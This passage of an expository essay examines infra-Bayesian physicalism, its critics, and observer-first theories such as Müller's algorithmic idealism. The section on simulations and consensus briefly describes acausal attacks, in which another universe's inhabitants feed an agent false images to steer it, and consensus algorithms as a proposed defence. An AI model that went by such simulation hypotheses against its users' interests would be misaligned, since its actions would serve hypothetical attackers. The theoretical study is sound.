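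The probability that the program doesn't run on 0 is therefore at most 1/3, whereas under the Copenhagen interpretation the agent fails to read 0 half the time. By symmetry, the probability that the program doesn't run on 1 is also at most 1/3. So the program runs on both readings with probability at least 1/3, and when it does, there are two copies of the agent that have seen different results. This resembles the many-worlds interpretation, except that some branches may contain no copy of the agent.

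The agreement with ordinary probabilities is only approximate. If the Copenhagen probability of an event is *p*, the upper probability that the agent's program never runs on it is between

$$1-\sqrt{1-(1-p)^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1-p$$

For *p* = 0.99, the limits are 0.00005 and 0.01, so the theory predicts that some copy of the agent will almost certainly see the event. For *p* = 0.0001, they are about 0.986 and 0.9999. This is a weaker kind of agreement, because the liberal transform can establish only that the event may well go unseen, not that it will.

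Losses also differ in single experiments. If the agent loses 1 when it reads 0 and nothing when it reads 1, its expected loss is 0.5 under the Copenhagen interpretation and at most 1/3 in the physicalist theory, where the best-off copy determines the loss. The essay proves that if the agent can always get from any situation to any other, the difference between the lowest achievable losses grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step becomes the same.

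The physicalist theory also gives a definite policy in the case of Wigner's friend, where a friend measures a particle inside a laboratory and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory, including the friend. If the friend believes that her measurement collapsed the state, her predictions about Wigner's result can conflict with his. Under the theory, a friend who cares about Wigner's result chooses the policy that is best assuming no collapse. A commenter on the essay objects that Wigner and his friend disagree only about when the collapse occurred, never about what they measure. This defends the Copenhagen interpretation as a tool for prediction, but it doesn't settle which policy the friend should choose.

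Several of the proofs rely on properties of the liberal transform. The upper probability that an observation occurs is always 1, because a more detailed universe could always contain another copy of the agent, so the essay studies the upper probability that it does *not* occur. The upper limit 1 − *p* comes from considering only the agent's memory tape and then adding the other measurements, which can only narrow the belief. The corresponding limit on losses also relies on the loss being monotonic. The lower limit is proved more directly, by checking a particular contribution against the definition of the transform.

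Kosoy later called the work a milestone, but cautioned that someone still had to recheck it for the non-monotonic version. The results for any fixed, finite list of measurements should still hold, because the upper probability that a program is not run is the same under both transforms. Combining longer and longer lists is harder, because extra detail can add possibilities under the conservative transform. If the proofs can be repaired, the theory might finally imply that an improbable result is unlikely to be seen by any copy of the agent.

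## Whether physicalism removes the privilege

Most of Kosoy and Appel's theorems are about the bridge transform. Their case that physicalism fixes the faults of Cartesian agents is a short series of informal arguments, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* later added more of the same kind. Some of these arguments are much better supported than others, and several depend on choices that someone has to make before the theory yields any results.

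### Doing without a bridge rule

A physicalist hypothesis concerns physical states and the outputs of programs, so it contains no rule for turning particles into pixels. Kosoy and Appel infer that the true hypothesis carries no penalty for such a rule and that the agent should therefore learn faster, but they have not proved that it learns faster.

David Matolcsi, a mathematician who studied the theory for three months on a research fellowship and reviewed it critically in 2023, gives one reason why a bridge rule slows learning. At first, the shortest program that fits a Cartesian agent's data lists the observations and then prints zeros forever. If the laws and starting state take 2,000 bits and the bridge rule takes 1,000, this list is shorter than the true program until the robot has seen about 3,000 bits. The physicalist version of the list must describe a world that runs the robot's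 program, *G*, on those observations, so it has to include *G*. If *G* takes 5,000 bits, the list is longer than the laws and starting state even before the robot has observed anything. The gain is modest, since 3,000 bits is less than two black-and-white images of 40 by 40 pixels.

A physicalist hypothesis must still connect the physics to the robot. Suppose the laws of physics are a program *T*, and *T* computes the history of a region that contains the robot's processor. *T*'s output for that region then depends on *G*'s output. Kosoy and Appel call this dependence an entanglement between the two programs, and they include it in the agent's beliefs about mathematics. An agent with enough computing power could in principle derive the connection from *T* and *G*, whereas in a Cartesian hypothesis someone has to write down the bridge rule as extra information.

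An agent without that power has to guess the connection or learn it. Matolcsi thinks this will make the true hypothesis long, because it must include beliefs about the outputs of programs and about how those outputs affect the physical world. Kosoy answers that every agent needs beliefs about programs it hasn't run, so physicalism is at no disadvantage. This answer covers the outputs but doesn't obviously cover their link to physics. The claim of faster learning depends on whether that link is easier to learn than a bridge rule, which is an open question.

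### The price of a strange exception

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* argues that a physicalist agent will not expect the fine-structure constant to double when its camera goes black, because describing the pixels in terms of fundamental physics is extremely complicated. Kosoy and Appel instead estimate that a hypothesis with special consequences for what the robot sees needs extra bits, roughly as many as the robot's source code contains.

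A hypothesis can use whichever description is shorter. Suppose that finding the camera in the physical world takes 1,000 bits, specifying the source code takes 5,000, and specifying the trigger and its consequence takes another 50. The exception then takes 1,050 bits, as before. For a robot with only 200 bits of source code, the exception might take as few as 250 bits, which is still far more than the 50 it would take for a Cartesian agent.

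This is a good argument but not a proof, because Kosoy and Appel had no simplicity prior for which to prove it. It also assumes that the prior gives no shortcut to *G*.

### Betting on one's own existence

The answer to the complaint about existence follows most directly from the definitions. As Kosoy told Filan, an agent can more or less ignore a world in which it doesn't exist, because its policy makes no difference there.

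Suppose the robot can bet on the cosmology in which someone builds it in nine universes out of ten, against the one in which someone builds it in one out of ten million. The prior weights are equal. If winning lowers its loss by *w* and losing raises it by *b*, the bet changes its expected loss by

$$-\tfrac12 \times 0.9\,w \;+\; \tfrac12 \times 10^{-7}\,b$$

The robot accepts whenever *b* is less than nine million times *w*. An ordinary Bayesian who treated the robot's existence as evidence would accept the same bets. But the robot's prior weights haven't changed, so its existence affects which bets it accepts rather than which cosmology it rates as more probable. People who think an observer shouldn't draw such strong conclusions from existing will object to the bets either way.

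Hypotheses with copies of the agent everywhere usually have little influence on its policy, but Kosoy and Appel mention an exception. If the loss depends only on the agent's actions and not on its observations, the agent's policy still matters in a world that runs *G* on every input. They call such losses contrived, but a person who wants never to lie, whatever the circumstances, has roughly that kind of preference.

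### Simulations and consensus

Kosoy and Appel concede that acausal attacks on physicalist agents are still possible. If the inhabitants of another universe run the robot's program on false images, their universe runs *G*, and the robot has to take that into account. The attackers lose only the advantage of a shorter bridge rule. In the earlier example, our universe took 2,000 bits to describe and theirs took 2,300, but the shorter bridge rule made the simulation hypothesis 100 bits shorter overall. Without bridge rules, it is 300 bits longer.

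But those lengths were invented, and the attackers might live in a universe simpler than ours. If theirs took 1,990 bits, the simulation would be 1,024 times as probable as the truth. Kosoy and Appel hope to handle such cases with "consensus" algorithms, which let an agent take an action only if it is acceptable under every hypothesis the agent considers reasonably probable.

This is practical only if the attackers' lead is small. If the truth has a probability of about one in 1,025, the agent can consult every hypothesis with a probability of at least one in 10,000, of which there can be at most 10,000. If the truth is $2^{100}$ times less probable than the simulation, there could be about $10^{30}$ hypotheses to consult, which would paralyse the agent as it would a KWIK learner.

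Kosoy and Appel say that consensus "should" work, but do not give an algorithm. Even with a successful algorithm, any hypothesis above the threshold can veto an action, so attackers who could no longer make the robot do something might still prevent it from doing anything useful.

Matolcsi accepts that physicalist agents avoid this trap, but he points out that few people have looked for similar ones. He also worries that an agent used to reasoning about copies of itself in other universes could make concessions to beings that don't exist, though he knows of no example. A commenter on his review calls the aim impossible, since an AI might have good reasons to believe that it is in a simulation. The commenter misreads the complaint, which was only about beliefs that depend on where the robot's own camera is.

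### The agent's own program

Every evaluation of a policy refers to *G*, because the agent keeps only the cases in which *G* follows that policy. The loss may also refer to *G*. Kosoy and Appel contrast maximizing one's own happiness, which depends on *G*, with maximizing Alice's happiness, which doesn't.

Some reference of this kind seems unavoidable in a theory of choice, since an agent has to know which events count as its decisions. AIXI goes further and states its hypotheses in terms of its own actions and observations. Two physicalist robots with different source code can have the same hypotheses and prior, and differ only in which program they look for. Their special position then affects how they act, but not how simple they think a law of physics is.

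The special status belongs to what *G* computes rather than to one way of writing it. Kosoy reads the newer definition of a hypothesis as requiring that the world run either both or neither of any two logically equivalent programs. So a rewritten version of the robot's software would still count as the robot if it gave the same output for every input.

Kosoy gives two reasons why the theory can apply to people even though most don't know their own source code. First, a person can follow the theory's advice by carrying out a procedure that refers to its own code, which amounts to running a physicalist agent in their head with their own goals. Second, someone who describes another person as a physicalist agent needs that person's code, but the person described does not. Kosoy also notes a complication with the first reply, which is that a program can refer to itself in more than one way. Different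 ways can lead to different decisions, so the theory may not give a unique answer.

### The list of programs

The designers also choose which programs the computational universes cover. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* notes that in toy examples, the list may contain only the agent's own program with its various inputs. That is harmless in a toy example but would be dangerous in a real prior. If every program on the list were *G* applied to some history, a hypothesis could refer to "*G* after an all-black image" in a few bits, and the exception for a black camera would again take only a few bits to describe. Even a position on a list of a million programs takes only 20 bits to state. The argument about source code therefore works only if a hypothesis has to spell out the code of any program it mentions, or if the list is so long that stating a position on it takes as many bits as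 spelling out the code.

The choice also affects which programs count as running. Suppose programs A and B each output 0 or 1, and the physical state records only whether their outputs match. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about both.

| How the designers treat B | What the physical state fixes |
|---|---|
| On the list with A | Whether the two outputs match |
| As part of the physical state | The output of A |
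| Left out | Possibly nothing about A |

Kosoy and Appel prove that these answers are consistent under the original, liberal transform. Leaving B out gives the least information about A, and including B as a program gives the most, once the agent takes B's actual output into account. They also prove that adding a program whose output is a function of other outputs on the list changes nothing. A longer list can therefore sharpen the agent's conclusions without contradicting them. This limits the damage from a badly chosen list, but the agent can still be unable to tell whether the world runs a program that the designer left out.

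A list of all programs would avoid the choice, but the 2021 definitions require a finite list. In 2023 Kosoy worked on extending them to infinite lists and found that the extension requires some information about how mathematical facts divide into separate outputs, as well as which computational universes are close to one another. The extension allows facts to be repackaged only if each new output depends on finitely many old ones and each old output affects finitely many new ones.

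### The language of physics

A simplicity prior needs a language in which to measure simplicity, and physicalism doesn't supply one. After 2021, Kosoy sketched a prior in which each hypothesis is a program that can look up outputs in two computational universes, the actual one and an alternative. The program returns "yes" or "no" for whether the physical world leaves the alternative open. It can return "no" only if it has looked up at least one output on which the two universes differ, so the world can rule out an alternative only if something in the world depends on an output that differs in that alternative. The program can also use random bits and bits about which the agent has Knightian uncertainty.

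This proposal mentions neither pixels nor particles, but the length of a program still depends on the machine that runs it. Matolcsi gives the example of a machine on which Russell's teapot, an undetectable teapot orbiting the Sun, takes only a few bits to describe. An agent that used this machine could believe in the teapot all its life without finding evidence against it. He thinks this problem has no objective solution, in physicalism or anywhere else.

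The towel would be a problem again on a machine where *G* was a single short instruction, but someone would have to build that machine for the purpose. A Cartesian agent can write short exceptions for its camera on any ordinary machine, because all its hypotheses already output pixels. The choice of language can therefore introduce privilege in both theories, but only the Cartesian one privileges the observer by default.

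### Computations as the things that matter

Kosoy says explicitly that the theory solves the problem of translating values between descriptions of the world by asserting that the correct vocabulary consists of programs' outputs and the facts about them that physics makes manifest. No observer is special in this vocabulary, but designers have to accept it before they can specify the agent's values.

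One advantage of physicalism is that all physicalist agents define their losses on the same kind of object. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* says that this makes it trivial to define when two agents want the same thing, whereas the rewards of Cartesian agents with different sensors can't be compared directly. The claim holds for unselfish agents that use the same list of programs. But two selfish agents with the same loss formula want different things, because the formula refers to the program of the agent using it.

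The essay also treats the number of problems that physicalism solves as a sign that the theory captures some "deeper truth", since an arbitrary fix for privilege would be unlikely to help with so many other problems. Matolcsi, though a critic, also thinks it a good sign that a theory built to repair Occam's razor offers an answer to the problem of translating values. But many of these benefits follow from the single decision to state losses in terms of computations, and someone who rejects that decision loses most of them, so they aren't independent evidence for the theory.

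Matolcsi is uneasy about the decision. As he reads the theory, an agent would be content to simulate each moment of a person's life on a different computer, with a thousand years between one moment and the next. It might even run some of the moments out of order, as long as it didn't need the earlier ones to work out the later ones. Most people would want to know more before agreeing to this, though a physicalist could reply that the person wouldn't notice. Matolcsi thinks that building such a disputed principle into a very powerful AI would override their views.

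Kosoy has also considered restoring some of the privilege. If humans turn out to be Cartesian agents, an AI that serves them could treat its user as special while still treating itself as an ordinary part of the world. Each hypothesis would then include a bridge rule that translates physical states into the user's actions and observations, and the AI's losses could depend on what the user experiences. Kosoy calls such an agent "transcartesian". Because the complexity of the user's bridge rule would count against a hypothesis, the agent might come to believe in a simulation that a pure physicalist would dismiss. She accepts this because the user would find the same simulation convincing, so the two would at least agree.

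### Whether manifest facts are objective

Kosoy and Appel ask whether there is an objective fact about which programs the world runs. The case of the agent that is sure that 2 + 2 is 4 suggests there isn't, since an agent could apparently make a computation happen by being sure of its result.

They offer a tentative reply. An agent that has learned a hypothesis is part of the physical world, so the world now contains the knowledge that the hypothesis is true. Other agents should be able to see this too. If a second agent knows that the first is a rational physicalist, it must agree that the fact is manifest once the first has learned the hypothesis.

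The reply works well for facts that an agent has worked out. If the robot calculates whether 13,872,901,381 is prime, its memory depends on the answer. An engineer who doesn't know the answer can still see that the world has computed it.

It works less well for facts that the agent takes for granted. Suppose a designer tosses a coin and, because it lands heads, builds the robot to be certain that the number is prime. Under all the robot's hypotheses, the world computes whether the number is prime. The engineer can see that the robot's memory would contain the word "prime" whether or not the number was prime, so nothing in it depends on the answer. The robot and the engineer therefore disagree about what the world computes, although they agree about all the physics.

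Even a rational agent would start with some certainties of this kind, because any prior rules out some combinations of outputs, if only to give the agent a working knowledge of logic. The agent will treat those exclusions as manifest facts even in imaginary universes that contain only hydrogen. So manifest facts seem to be objective only among agents that take the same things for granted.

Kosoy and Appel suggested proving agreement theorems for physicalist agents, which might show how much these agents must have in common. They consider such theorems important for ruling out acausal attacks, because an AI shouldn't believe a hypothesis that its user would be irrational to believe.

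### The length of the agent's source code

Kosoy told Filan that going from a Cartesian theory to a physicalist one is "similar to having a better prior". For a selfish agent, the resemblance is exact enough to cause trouble. Kosoy and Appel say that such an agent's physicalist reasoning can be rewritten as Cartesian reasoning with a peculiar prior, *P*, over actions and observations. But Solomonoff's prior, *M*, already covers every computable prior up to a constant. For every string *x*,

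$$M(x) \ge c\,2^{-K(P)}\,P(x)$$

where *c* depends only on the machine. AIXI should therefore do about as well as a physicalist agent once it has made up for a fixed disadvantage, and the new theory looks unnecessary.

Kosoy and Appel answer that the constant isn't small. Describing *P* requires describing the program that the agent looks for in the world, so *K(P)* includes the length of the agent's source code. If some hypotheses contain several copies of the agent, *P* also depends on the agent's loss function. AIXI has no source code because it is uncomputable.

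A computable Cartesian agent does have source code, but if it is highly intelligent, the code must be long. This follows from Kosoy and Appel's score for source code, $-\log_2 p$, where *p* is the chance that a random policy does at least as well. If the random policies come from a simplicity prior, the agent's own policy turns up with a probability of at least about $2^{-K(G)}$, and it obviously does as well as itself. Therefore

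$$p \ge 2^{-K(G)}, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad -\log_2 p \le K(G)$$

up to a constant. An agent with a score of 10,000 needs roughly 10,000 bits of code, and as a Cartesian agent it gives physicalism a prior weight of about $2^{-10{,}000}$.

By Solomonoff's bound, this adds about 6,900 to the agent's total prediction error. A defender of AIXI can call that increase small, as with bridge rules, but the same replies about rare and uncorrected mistakes apply.

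Intelligence may not require long code, because a search program can be very short and still very capable, as a commenter on Kosoy's research agenda pointed out. Such a program needs only a general method, a goal, and a number that sets how long to search, and a fast-growing function can specify an enormous number in a few bits. Kosoy agreed that this was important and said that a realistic measure would have to count computing time as well as length. Kosoy and Appel had already allowed that intelligence need not require long code in agents with limited computing power. They suggested that a similar penalty might come from the size of the state space needed to translate a physicalist hypothesis into a Cartesian one. Until someone works this out, the universality objection has an answer only for ideal agents, not practical ones.

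The reverse translation adds just as much complexity. A Cartesian hypothesis in physicalist form has to identify the agent's actions with the outputs of *G*, so it too includes the source code. A highly intelligent physicalist agent therefore gives Cartesian dualism a tiny prior weight. If it really were a player outside its world, like Demski and Garrabrant's Alexei, it would need a great deal of data to find out. Each theory's prior is biased against the other theory by about the same amount, so the argument shows that the two priors differ greatly, but not which is better. Preferring the physicalist prior requires a reason to think that the agent is part of the physical world, and the engineers who built the robot have many such reasons.

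Kosoy and Appel suggest measuring description length relative to the agent's own source code, so that mentioning *G* adds nothing to the length. For selfish agents this would make the two theories roughly equivalent, and it might help Cartesian algorithms reason like physicalists. Descriptions of what *G* sees would presumably also become short, which would bring back the exception for the black camera.

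### What nobody has proved about learning

Matolcsi found surprisingly few results when he studied infra-Bayesianism. He could rarely name a good property that had been proved for infra-Bayesian agents and that AIXI was known to lack, though he thought the output impressive for two people working on hard problems. The main theorem connecting physicalist and Cartesian agents is consistent with his assessment, since it shows that they agree when a fixed boundary exists, not that physicalist agents do better without one.

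He called infra-Bayesian physicalism a failed framework, mainly because of the monotonicity principle, which he saw no way to remove without changing the whole machinery. He added that a better account of Occam's razor shouldn't require him to change his basic values first. His objection is now much weaker, because the conservative transform of 2025 drops the principle and keeps most of the machinery. His advice to look for a theory without Knightian uncertainty also has a problem, because with a single probability distribution the bridge transform implies that more or less every program is running.

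His complaint about the lack of results still applies. The usual way to show that an agent learns is to prove a regret bound, which limits how much worse the agent does than if it had known the truth from the start. Neither the 2021 theory nor its 2025 revision has one.

Kosoy has proposed a definition of what such an agent should learn. In general, the agent can't learn which physical hypothesis is true, because some experiments are traps. A robot, for example, can't safely jump to find out whether a fall would destroy it. The agent can learn mathematics if it has enough computing power and can ignore the side effects of its calculations. Kosoy argues that an agent that learned enough mathematics would plan almost perfectly according to its prior about physics.

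Her proposed agent has three parts. A Learner runs experiments on a Simulator, which is a general-purpose computer, for a training time *τ*. It then writes a program for a Controller, which deals with the outside world. In simplified notation, the agent learns if

$$\sum_{\tau<N} \ell_\tau \;\le\; \sum_{\tau<N}\Bigl[\min_{\pi}\ell_\tau(\pi) + q_\tau\,\epsilon\Bigr]$$

where $\ell_\tau$ is the agent's loss with training time *τ*, and $\ell_\tau(\pi)$ is what the loss would have been if it had used policy *π* at that stage. The number $q_\tau$ is the upper probability that the world contains a copy of the agent that has followed its rule so far. The allowance *ε* depends on what the agent has to learn and must shrink to zero as *N* grows.

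If *N* is 1,000 and *ε* is 0.02, an agent that certainly exists may lose at most 20 more in total than it would have lost with the best policy at each stage. If $q_\tau$ is always 0.1, it may lose at most 2 more. The agent therefore can't meet the standard by doing badly in the few worlds where it exists and relying on all the others to bring down the average. Kosoy measures $\ell_\tau$ slightly leniently because the agent has to choose some experiments at random, and with enough copies of it, some will be unlucky.

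This is a goal for a future theorem, and it leaves two old difficulties in place. First, the guarantee covers mathematics, while beliefs about physics come from the prior. If the prior made the robot afraid of black images, learning in this sense wouldn't cure the fear. Second, the proposal restores a kind of boundary, because the agent has to trust the Simulator's reports and the Controller's fixed set of actions and observations. Otherwise, as Kosoy puts it, the external interface would lose its meaning. The hypotheses still describe the world without a special observer, but the standard for judging the learner depends on where its designers drew the lines between its parts.

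The conservative transform doesn't fully remove the monotonicity principle from learning either. Kosoy thinks an agent can learn that a program is running, for example by finding a screen that depends on the program's output, but can't become confident that a program is not running. This limits the guarantees possible for an agent that wants to prevent a computation, which is the kind of agent the transform was meant to allow.

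## Theories that start from the observer, 2020 to 2026

Markus Müller, a physicist in Vienna, and Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, start from the observer and try to recover physics, whereas Kosoy and Appel start from physics and try to find the observer in it. Müller starts from the observer because he thinks physics leaves some questions about an observer's own future unanswered. Taylor does so because she thinks a claim about physics has a precise meaning only if some agent could test it.

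### A question for the doctor

Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, imagines a dying patient in the year 2048. A company will scan the patient, destroying the body, and run a simulation of the patient on a computer a few days later. The patient asks the doctor, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor, a convinced physicalist, laughs and calls this a non-question, since the patient already knows that there is a human being now and that there will be a running program later.

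No outsider could settle the matter by experiment. If asked, the simulated person would say they had just woken up from their deathbed, even if the patient had died and been replaced by a copy with false memories. Müller admits that one can side with the doctor and treat the question as vague, like the question of whether viruses are alive. He prefers to assume that it always has an answer, and to build a theory that gives one.

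### Algorithmic probability as a law of nature

Müller's algorithmic idealism has two postulates. First, an observer at any moment is just a pattern of information, called a self state, and everything about its past and future depends on this pattern alone. Second, the observer turns into another self state at random, with the probabilities that a universal method of induction would give. A person's self state might be something like the pattern of connections in their brain, but the theory covers all patterns, including those nobody would call an observer.

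In the simplest version, the bit model, a self state is a finite string of bits, *x*, which grows one bit at a time. The probability that the next bit is *b* is Solomonoff's *M(b | x)*. If the string so far is *n* ones, the probability that the next bit is a zero is on the order of 1/*n* for most values of *n*, so long patterns tend to continue.

Solomonoff used *M* to predict data that come from an outside source. The bit model has no outside source, and *M* itself gives the actual chances of what will happen to the observer. Hutter's rule selects a universe and a program that locates the observer in it, whereas Müller keeps only the observer's data. Because *M* depends on the choice of universal machine, he counts a result as a prediction only if it holds for every such machine.

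The theory has to agree with ordinary physics wherever people have tested physics. Müller's example is a camera that films Times Square and stores everything on a hard disc. Physics gives a probability to each possible recording. If a computer could in principle calculate these probabilities, *M*'s predictions will almost certainly approach them as the recording grows, by the same theorem that shows Solomonoff's method predicts well. An observer whose self state was that recording would therefore, in the long run, see what physics predicts.

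### How an external world appears

That argument assumes that a lawful world produced the recording. Müller also wants to explain why there seems to be a lawful world at all. For this he relies on a theorem he calls "inverse Solomonoff induction", which he proved for the bit model in a 2020 technical paper, *Law without Law*.

The theorem assumes that the observer's bits arrive one at a time with the probabilities given by *M*. Let *μ* be any computable rule that assigns probabilities to sequences of bits. Then with a probability of at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$,

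$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\bigl|M(b\mid x_1\dots x_n)-\mu(b\mid x_1\dots x_n)\bigr| = 0$$

for both values of *b*. The observer's future therefore always has some chance of settling into the pattern *μ*, and the guaranteed chance is larger for simpler patterns.

This bound follows from two properties of *M*, up to a constant that depends on the machine. First, *M* assigns any set of sequences at least about $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that *μ* assigns it. Second, if *μ* generates the bits, *M*'s predictions converge to *μ*'s with probability 1. The set of sequences on which the predictions converge therefore has probability 1 under *μ* and at least about $2^{-K(\mu)}$ under *M*.

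Once the predictions have converged, the observer can reason as if it were part of a process that generates *μ*. A short program for *μ* starts from a simple state, follows fixed rules, and usually involves much more than the observer's own data, such as a brick about to land on the observer's foot. Müller identifies this process with the external world and its simple starting state with the Big Bang. He describes the observer as "effectively embedded" in the world, but regards the process as a convenient fiction that no actual machine runs.

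The theorem is weaker than this picture suggests. For a rule of 1,000 bits, the guaranteed chance is only $2^{-1000}$. Each computable rule has its own minimum, but the theorem doesn't show that the chances of all the rules add up to anything near 1, so a large share of the probability could belong to sequences that never settle into a computable pattern. The theorem shows that a lawful world can emerge from *M*, which already favours simple patterns by definition, but not that an observer should expect one.

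The rule *μ* must also pick out the observer's data. Müller mentions in a footnote that both the world and the observer's place in it must be simple, so a long bridge rule counts against a world here just as it does for AIXI. A world with 300 bits of laws and an 800-bit rule for finding the observer's data has much simpler physics than one with 800 bits of laws and a 200-bit rule, but its guaranteed chance is $2^{100}$ times smaller.

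Another limitation of the bit model is that its observers never forget anything, because each string contains all the earlier ones. Müller considers this unrealistic and is working on a replacement. He expects that an observer that can forget would remain in a world only while it remembers enough to point to that world. After a drastic loss of memory, it could "fall out of the world" and later find itself in another. He has not yet proved the emergence theorem for a version with forgetting.

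### Whether two observers share a world

A theory that builds the world from one observer's data seems solipsistic, and Müller responds to this objection by comparing two probabilities. Suppose Alice is in a lawful world where her friend Bob will probably watch tomorrow's sunrise. The laws of her world give a probability for how the information in Bob's brain will change, which Müller calls $P_{\text{3rd}}$. *M* also gives probabilities for Bob's self state, called $P_{\text{1st}}$. If the two were very different, Alice could hug the Bob in her world without affecting what Bob himself was likely to feel.

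Bob's brain contains a huge amount of information about the world, including traces of its laws. A good method of induction could infer those laws from his self state and would then predict much the same future for him as Alice's physics does. In the bit model, it is a theorem that $P_{\text{1st}}$ approaches $P_{\text{3rd}}$ as Bob takes in more bits, with probability 1 under the laws of Alice's world.

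The agreement can fail when Bob's self state is much simpler than the process that determines his future in Alice's world. Müller's example is Charlie, who lives in a computer simulation. The computer's owner pauses the simulation and puts a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to Charlie's house. The Charlie on the screen will almost certainly see the rabbit. But her self state hasn't changed, so if it takes 60 bits to specify the rabbit, the place and the time, her own chance of seeing it is only about $2^{-60}$. She will almost certainly go on living in a world without it. Müller calls whoever does see the rabbit a "probabilistic changeling". She is as conscious as Charlie was and remembers Charlie's life, but she is an extremely unlikely continuation of it.

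The same reasoning applies to Boltzmann brains, chance arrangements of matter that briefly match a human brain, false memories included. In a large enough universe, they could vastly outnumber ordinary brains. In algorithmic idealism their number doesn't matter, because an observer's future depends on its pattern and not on how many copies exist. By induction, an observer with a lifetime of memories of Earth should expect another ordinary moment on Earth.

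Switching off Charlie's simulation would not harm her either, provided that nobody had interfered with it. Her chances depend on her self state, which exists as a mathematical pattern whether or not a computer represents it. Kosoy and Appel's theory implies instead that the shutdown would be the worst thing that could happen to Charlie if she were one of their selfish agents and no other copy of her existed.

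### Wigner's friend without quantum mechanics

Charlie's case depends on Müller's postulates. In *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, Jones and Müller (2024) describe cases that don't need those postulates, in which private predictions still differ from an outside description. In the quantum thought experiment, Wigner's friend makes a measurement inside a closed laboratory while Wigner treats the whole laboratory as one quantum system. Jones and Müller use only classical physics and a machine that can copy people.

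Freya goes into a laboratory, where a machine duplicates her. One copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room. Both then fall asleep, lose their memories of the rooms, and merge into one Freya. Before the experiment, Freya wonders what colour she will see. A complete physical description includes one Freya in each room but has no single quantity for "the colour Freya sees". Wigner can't find the probability that she will see blue by repeating the experiment, because every run produces one copy in each room, so any value between 0 and 1 fits everything he could record.

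Jones and Müller call this limitation Restriction A: for some experiments, a physical theory provides no joint probabilities for the observations of all the agents involved. Freya could get a probability by adding a principle from outside physics. The philosopher Adam Elga proposed that someone who might be any of several identical copies should consider each equally likely, which would give 1/2 for each colour.

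The other experiment shows what can happen when agents add such a principle. Freya and Wigner fall asleep together in a laboratory, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine turns Freya into 99 copies but leaves Wigner alone. If it lands tails, it copies nobody. Now imagine a thousand such laboratories, each with its own Freya and Wigner. About 500 coins land heads, which makes 49,500 Freyas in heads laboratories and 500 in tails laboratories. By Elga's principle, Freya should give tails a probability of 500/50,000, or 1/100. The Wigners divide evenly, so each should say 1/2. In general, for *N* laboratories and *M* copies (here just a number),

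$$P_{\text{Freya}}(\text{tails}) \approx \frac{N/2}{NM/2+N/2} = \frac{1}{M+1}, \qquad P_{\text{Wigner}}(\text{tails}) \approx \frac12$$

Jones and Müller reduce the thousand laboratories to one by assuming that Freya's prediction wouldn't change if she learned the number of her laboratory before the toss. She then faces a single coin and still gives tails a probability of 1/100, while Wigner, who has the same information and uses the same theory, gives it 1/2. This conflicts with a natural consistency requirement. If Wigner is certain that someone with exactly his knowledge and theory is almost sure of heads, he should be almost sure of heads himself. Jones and Müller conclude that Elga's principle, the assumption about laboratory numbers and the consistency requirement cannot all be true.

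They also show that no joint distribution can produce both predictions. In a single laboratory, Freya sees tails exactly when Wigner does, so a joint distribution would have to give the two events the same probability.

Each of them would bet sensibly using their own probability. Suppose a ticket costs 90 cents and pays a dollar on heads. If all the Freyas in the thousand laboratories buy one, they gain 9 cents each on average, while the Wigners would lose 40 cents each if they did the same. But this counts every copy's winnings separately. If the copies in each laboratory shared their money and could buy only one ticket between them, Freya should refuse the bet, as Wigner does. As with Dai's prisoner, the disagreement may be about which outcomes to count rather than what the coin will do.

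Elga's principle is also the easiest of the three assumptions to give up. People who answer 1/2 in the Sleeping Beauty problem would not accept it here, and Müller's own theory doesn't need it, since the number of copies has no effect on an observer's chances. Freya's two coloured rooms are the stronger case because they show, without any such principle, that physics doesn't answer her question. A follower of the philosopher Derek Parfit could reply that the question assumes a single persisting Freya, and that there isn't one. Kosoy and Appel's agent wouldn't need an answer, because the world runs the agent's program on both colours and the agent would choose an action for each.

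The quantum version is more restrictive. In 2020, Bong and colleagues described an experiment with four observers. Quantum theory predicts results that no joint distribution of their observations can reproduce, unless one gives up a principle of locality or the assumption that the experimenters' choices are free. If the predictions are right, the same restriction applies to every future theory. Jones and Müller do not claim this for the classical cases, where a later theory could add a rule for copies.

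Jones and Müller's classical cases would be much easier to carry out, using computer-simulated minds in place of people. They cite an estimate by Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2023) that a one-second human thought would take a mind simulated on a quantum computer about ten billion seconds, or several centuries. Jones and Müller estimate that copying and merging minds on an ordinary computer would slow them down by a factor of not much more than a hundred.

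Even then, only the copies would see whether a private prediction came true. In a Q&A added to the 2026 update of *Algorithmic Idealism*, Müller replies that a single theory makes both the private and the public predictions, so success with the public ones is evidence for the private ones. But he designed the theory to agree with ordinary physics wherever others can check, so success there can't favour it over ordinary physics combined with either Elga's principle or the doctor's answer. Müller adds that his theory predicts a lawful external world, whereas physics assumes one. That would be an advantage if the emergence theorem showed that such a world was likely.

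### Physics as something an agent can test

Taylor's 2020 account starts with an agent that can observe, think and act freely, and has no law for what the agent will see next. Taylor asks what such an agent could mean by a claim about the world. Her answer follows the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that a scientific claim must be open to refutation. She adds that a refutation requires someone who can carry out the test and see the result.

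The simplest claims have the form "if I do *A*, I will see *O*", which an agent can test by doing *A*. The claim "if someone strikes this match, it will light" can be tested only by an agent that can strike the match, so Taylor defines causes in terms of what agents can do. Most theories of choice instead explain the consequences of actions through physics, and agency through those consequences.

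A law of physics becomes a claim about an experiment. In Taylor's example, an agent chooses a height, drops an object from it, and later reads a printout of the object's height in every millisecond, recorded by a camera to the nearest millimetre. If the object starts at 1,000 mm, constant gravity implies that the printout will show 951 after 100 milliseconds and 804 after 200. The agent can refute the law for this apparatus by finding a starting height that gives the wrong numbers, but it cannot refute the claim that gravity works this way everywhere. The agent also needs a small bridge rule, the assumption that the printout comes from the camera.

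Taylor then applies the method to the agent itself. Suppose the agent can look up everything a certain computer has done, and suspects that it runs on that computer. The suspicion is false if there is any policy under which the agent would see or do one thing at some moment while the computer's records showed another. Several computers can pass this test at once, so the account allows for copies of the agent.

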